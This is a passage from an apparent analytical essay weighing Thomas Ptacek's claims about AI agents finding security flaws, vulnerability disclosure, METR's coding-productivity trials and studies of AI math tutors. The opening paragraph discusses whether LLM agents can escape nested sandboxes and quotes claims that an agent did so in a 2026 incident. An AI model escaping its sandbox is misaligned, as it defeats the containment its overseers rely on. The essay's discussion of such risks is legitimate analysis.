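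Others doubted that agents could get through layers of defence. The user staticassertion described a program locked inside several nested isolated environments and thought an LLM very unlikely to break out of all of them in one attempt. Ptacek sees each layer as the same problem again. In July 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face, he went further in a comment that Willison also quoted. He wrote that even a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could do "this kind of sandbox escape", and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. He was criticizing sandboxes as much as praising models, and his comment doesn't answer staticassertion, whose example was a very good sandbox.

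### Finding flaws and fixing them

Jericho, a self-described AI skeptic who follows vulnerability records closely, agreed with the direction of Ptacek's forecast but questioned its speed. A couple of years earlier, Jericho had asked ChatGPT to look for a simple type of flaw in one project. Every answer was wrong, and some of the files it named didn't exist. Jericho also thought the essay overlooked the flaws in AI software itself. OpenClaw, an AI package, had 265 vulnerabilities disclosed in 69 days.

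In March, Ptacek conceded that maintainers had been right to complain about false reports, but he expected their problem to become a steady supply of real ones. That had happened at curl by late May, according to a post that usef- quoted on Hacker News. The project was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and "the quality is way higher than ever before". AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* also says that the best results are improving, even as worthless reports multiply. Unlike curl, AISLE has a commercial interest in this claim because it builds such a system.

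Some users in the essay's thread thought the same models would solve the problem. One of them, stavros, asked why developers wouldn't run the models first and patch every flaw they found. Ptacek thinks this will roughly work for browsers and phones, which are maintained by experts and update automatically. He is more worried about routers, printers and hospital equipment, where installing a patch may mean driving to a building and pressing a button. Attackers with rare skills used to ignore such targets because a good browser flaw was worth more. Agents cost so little to run that attackers can now pursue both.

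Michał Zalewski, who wrote a leading fuzzer, raised a more basic objection in *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), an episode of Security Cryptography Whatever, the podcast Ptacek co-hosts. Zalewski called the technology real and amazing, but said that zero-days were generally not how companies got breached and that five times as many wouldn't fundamentally change the situation. He pointed instead to companies losing track of what they run, leaving old software unpatched and employing people who fall for fraudulent emails. Defenders can also use the same models to check their own code, whereas a well-targeted fraudulent email is much easier to write than to stop. Ptacek, who called himself the "maximalist" in the conversation, didn't really contest this. He said his interest was "almost purely on the capability side", and that how open-source projects handle the findings was a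 valid problem but only of passing interest to him.

Curl's experience supports Ptacek on discovery. In the post that usef- quoted, the project said it had not been in this situation before in thirty years. But more reported flaws need not mean more break-ins, so Zalewski's objection still holds. The essay's title also predicts that human researchers will lose their work to agents, and the reports don't show how many have.

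Someone still has to fix the flaws that models find. In an online discussion among open-source developers, one participant argued that every affected project should stop adding features and work only on patches, because quick AI fixes would leave code that nobody could repair later. Another replied by describing a hobby project whose owner spends an hour or two a month on it and had suddenly received 30 security reports in one month. Paperwork also causes delays. A maintainer wrote on Hacker News that GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, now took three or four weeks to assign a flaw its catalogue number, up from two or three days. These are individual reports, but they give some reason to doubt that small projects can keep up, the question Ptacek raised in March.

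### Disclosing flaws

Under "coordinated disclosure", the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing it. In a Hacker News thread of May 2026 on whether AI had made such delays useless, Ptacek argued that they had been failing for years. Specialists could always find the flaw by comparing the patched version with the old one, and tools for comparing compiled programs had long let them do this even when the source code was secret. The industry could ignore the problem while the comparison took rare skill, but "AIs have vaporized the pretense". He wrote that several organisations now run every change to Linux through LLM prompts to check whether it fixes a vulnerability.

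He gave no source for that. In the blog post under discussion, the author tested models by showing them a change and asking directly whether it was a security patch. Another user objected that asking this way makes a yes more likely, and the author agreed that the test added little evidence.

Ptacek was "weirdly comfortable" with the prospect. He had never accepted that information about a flaw should be withheld for the convenience of system administrators, because the delay also hides it from people who could protect themselves without a patch. One user asked what those people could do besides switch off their servers. Another said that organisations able to patch within hours were already fine, while everyone else took days or weeks. That user concluded that easier attacks made coordination more important.

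Ptacek's argument is convincing for the period after a patch becomes public. It is weaker for the period before, when there is no patched code to compare with the original, although secrecy helps less even then if several people with the same model are likely to find the same flaw. He is clearer about what he doesn't want than about what should replace the old processes. In the March essay he feared that frightened lawmakers would restrict vulnerability research, which would burden defenders while attackers used freely available Chinese models. A friend of his who works on policy thought this unlikely. When a user in the May thread asked what processes should replace the old ones, Ptacek replied, "The actual policy responses to it, I couldn't say!"

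## Can personal experience stand against studies of productivity and learning?

A crash can confirm a security flaw that an agent reports, but it is harder to confirm that an LLM saved a programmer time, because nobody knows how long the same task would have taken without it. Ptacek often argues from his own experience anyway. In May 2025 he answered doubts about coding agents by saying that he worked with them daily, and in October he answered doubts about LLM tutors by describing six months of his own study. Researchers have run randomized controlled trials of both uses. They randomly choose which tasks or people get the tool, so that they can attribute a difference in results to it.

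### The METR trial

METR published the best-known trial of programming speed in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers chose the tasks, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, much the same setup as in stefan_'s failed TensorRT test.

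Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer than they would have without AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, so the true average slowdown for developers like these could have been close to zero. The developers' misjudgment is much harder to doubt, because even at the bottom of that interval, people who thought they had saved a fifth of their time had saved none.

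This matters for anyone who argues from experience, because the developers were experts judging their own recent work in code they knew well, and on average they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. In METR's breakdown of their time, they spent a smaller share on coding, testing and research when they used AI, and a larger share on prompting and waiting. One Hacker News user suggested from this that the work may have felt shorter because it was easier. If so, Ptacek could be right that agents relieve programmers of tedious code even where they save no time.

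Ptacek's essay on skeptics appeared while METR was still collecting data. The Hacker News threads of July 2025 contain no confirmed comment from him on the trial or any other productivity study. The reply closest to his position came from Willison, who suspected that LLM tools have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect. Willison noted on Hacker News that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, and that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had sped up. Ptacek had made a ruder version of this argument in May, when he said that disappointed users were mostly using the tool wrong.

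One of the trial's authors answered Willison in the same thread. Earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools than the trial's participants, so inexperience doesn't explain why this result was different. More than 90% of the participants had reasonable experience of prompting LLMs. METR had also described the participants' experience to expert forecasters, who still predicted far too large a speedup. And long practice with AI might make people worse at working without it, so the tool would look better without helping them more. The author accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire and that the trial couldn't test this, but a single fast developer is weak evidence for it.

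The trial is also limited to 16 people working on large projects they already understood, and several users in the thread said that AI helped them more with unfamiliar code or new projects. Its tools were current at the time, though. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised METR for testing state-of-the-art models when many studies still relied on older ones.

An average also reveals little about any one programmer. In the discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reported asking METR for an individual result. The estimated speedup ranged from −200% to 40%, which suggests a slowdown but rules out very little. Each developer had done only about 15 tasks. METR's trial therefore can't refute Ptacek's account of his own work, and he couldn't confirm it by timing himself on a few tasks.

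### Later measurements

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI, but also because it had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks where AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026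 than a year earlier.

These refusals show how much people valued the tool or expected from it, since they were turning down paid work on their own projects to avoid giving it up. But they are weak evidence for Ptacek, because METR was trying to find out whether such expectations are right, and the participants in the first trial had also believed that AI was saving them time.

Two other METR projects produced much larger estimates. In a February analysis of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code had cut the time for the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analyst called this a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. One reason is that people take on different work when AI makes it faster. A researcher might use AI to build, in a fraction of the usual time, an interactive dashboard that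 was never important to the project.

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that their gain in value in March 2025 had been 1.3 times, though METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time. The people and the questions were different, so both results could be right, but the survey can't establish whether they are.

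METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. This is a good reason to doubt claims like that of sneak, who wrote in the thread on Ptacek's essay of having become a "9-15x" programmer.

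Faster coding also may not mean faster delivery, because someone still has to settle the requirements and review and test the code. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog post updated in October 2026, reports that DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has linked AI adoption to both higher output and greater instability. The early-2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, which are far more capable. Most of the later evidence points to a speedup, though there is still no reliable figure for its size.

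### Whose experience counts?

In October 2025, Hacker News users argued about the value of testimony in a thread on an essay called "LLMs are the ultimate demoware". Demoware is software that impresses in a demonstration but disappoints in daily use. empath75 found it hard to believe that LLMs were useless when millions of people used them. rsynnott replied that the same reasoning would support homeopathy and dowsing.

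Willison answered that many of these users were professionals he had respected long before they used an LLM. rsynnott objected that Linus Pauling had won two Nobel prizes and still promoted huge doses of vitamin C. Willison said he trusted software experts more about software than about vitamins. This is a sensible distinction, but METR's participants were also software experts talking about software. Another user, kiitos, added that equally qualified people were reporting the opposite.

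Willison made the one attempt to look at output instead. When the user jdiff asked where the expected renaissance in open-source software was, Willison searched GitHub for proposed changes that credited an AI tool. He found about 147,000 that mentioned Claude, and project owners had accepted 84% of them. The user pizlonator pointed out that an LLM might just be good at producing many worthless changes. Willison agreed that lines of code are a bad measure of productivity, but defended his figures as a measure of how widely people use the tools.

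### Six months of mathematics

Ptacek joined the thread because the essay had used mathematics tutoring as an example, which he found "wild". He had spent a little over six months on Math Academy, an online course, and gone from roughly second-year high-school algebra to the second part of a university calculus sequence. He said LLMs had been "a huge part" of what made this effective. They rephrased explanations he hadn't understood, found the step where a calculation had gone wrong and invented extra practice problems. He asked at what point in six months of continuous work this would "stop being a 'demo'".

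That is a good answer to the word "demoware", because a demonstration doesn't last six months. But Ptacek went further and left no room for reasonable disagreement about LLM tutoring, though he accepted it about LLMs in production software. He wrote that calling LLM tutoring demoware was "telling on yourself", and he didn't think anyone could try an LLM in a mathematics course and reach that conclusion.

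Some replies were about errors. The user tjr had seen LLMs fabricate calculations and would hesitate to rely on one alone, but supposed that Math Academy reduced the risk. Ptacek recalled no wrong answers from recent models. A mathematician posting as getnormality had tried LLMs as tutors and reported "a lot of mistakes" and shortcuts. The mathematician argued that people sometimes prefer intuitive but inaccurate explanations, so an expert should check the teaching, or someone should show that the students had learned.

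Ptacek's recollection deserves some weight because Math Academy partly checked what the LLM taught him. It sets its own problems and marks the answers, so he would probably have lost marks if the LLM had taught him a bad method, much as a compiler catches a call to an invented function. A wrong explanation that still leads to the right answer is harder to catch, and his recollection would leave out any errors he didn't notice.

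Others objected that students learn through struggle, which a tutor that is always ready to explain might take away. The essay's author, posting as csmeyer, wrote that he had asked whether a student would *want* to interact with the tutor, which he considered separate from whether it could teach well. Ptacek's experience doesn't help much to answer his question, because Ptacek had chosen to study calculus as an adult.

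The LLM's contribution is also hard to separate from the course's. Ptacek called Math Academy one of the three most "mindblowing" learning resources he had ever used, and felt it kept him at the limit of what he could absorb. His progress is evidence that the two work well together, but he might have learned much of the same calculus from the course alone.

### Trials of AI tutors

Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested a similar combination over two school years in *One Click Away*, a study of students who were behind in mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned some grades to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons.

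The program raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A gain of 0.07 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile. Students who took part for a full year gained an estimated 0.14. But Khan Academy without an AI tutor produces similar gains per hour of practice, and Oreopoulos and Low write that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it."

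Records of students' Khanmigo use support csmeyer's concern. Nearly all students (96%) tried it at least once, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and asked for its help in just 17% of sessions in which they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

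Oreopoulos and Low summarise some smaller and shorter trials that had larger effects. In eleven schools in Ghana, Henkel and colleagues found gains of about 0.36 standard deviations from two sessions a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor built for one physics course. On a test taken straight afterwards, undergraduates had gained about twice as much from the tutor as from a well-designed class. The Tennessee trial measured what students do when a tutor is simply available to them for a long time, which neither of these trials shows.

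An AI tutor can also do harm if students use it to avoid thinking. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version that offered only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. In another Tennessee experiment, with more than 6,000 students, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports that those with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. The thread's worry about struggle was reasonable, but struggling alone isn't always better. When university students studied an economics text with a GPT-4 tutor, most of the benefit went to those who could use it from the start rather than those who had to work alone for the first ten minutes.

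There is also some evidence on whether AI tutors' mistakes hold students back. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils in the AI sessions did at least as well as those with human tutors, but an expert vetted every message before a pupil saw it, and Ptacek had nobody to do that for him. *StudentBench* (2026) is closer to his situation. Its AI tutors planned the lessons, taught by text and wrote their own practice problems and answer keys. Students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, gained as much from them as from human tutors, despite any mistakes the AI tutors made.

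*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes. Students learned more with AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses, though the result may not carry over to a chatbot that no instructor has adapted.

Ptacek's account of his own learning is still plausible. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. Ptacek's mistake was to assume that anyone who tried an LLM in a mathematics course would have the same experience. Even for keen adults, it is unclear how much the LLM adds to a good course. To find out, researchers could recruit people who had already chosen Math Academy, give an LLM tutor to a random half of them, and test everyone without it.
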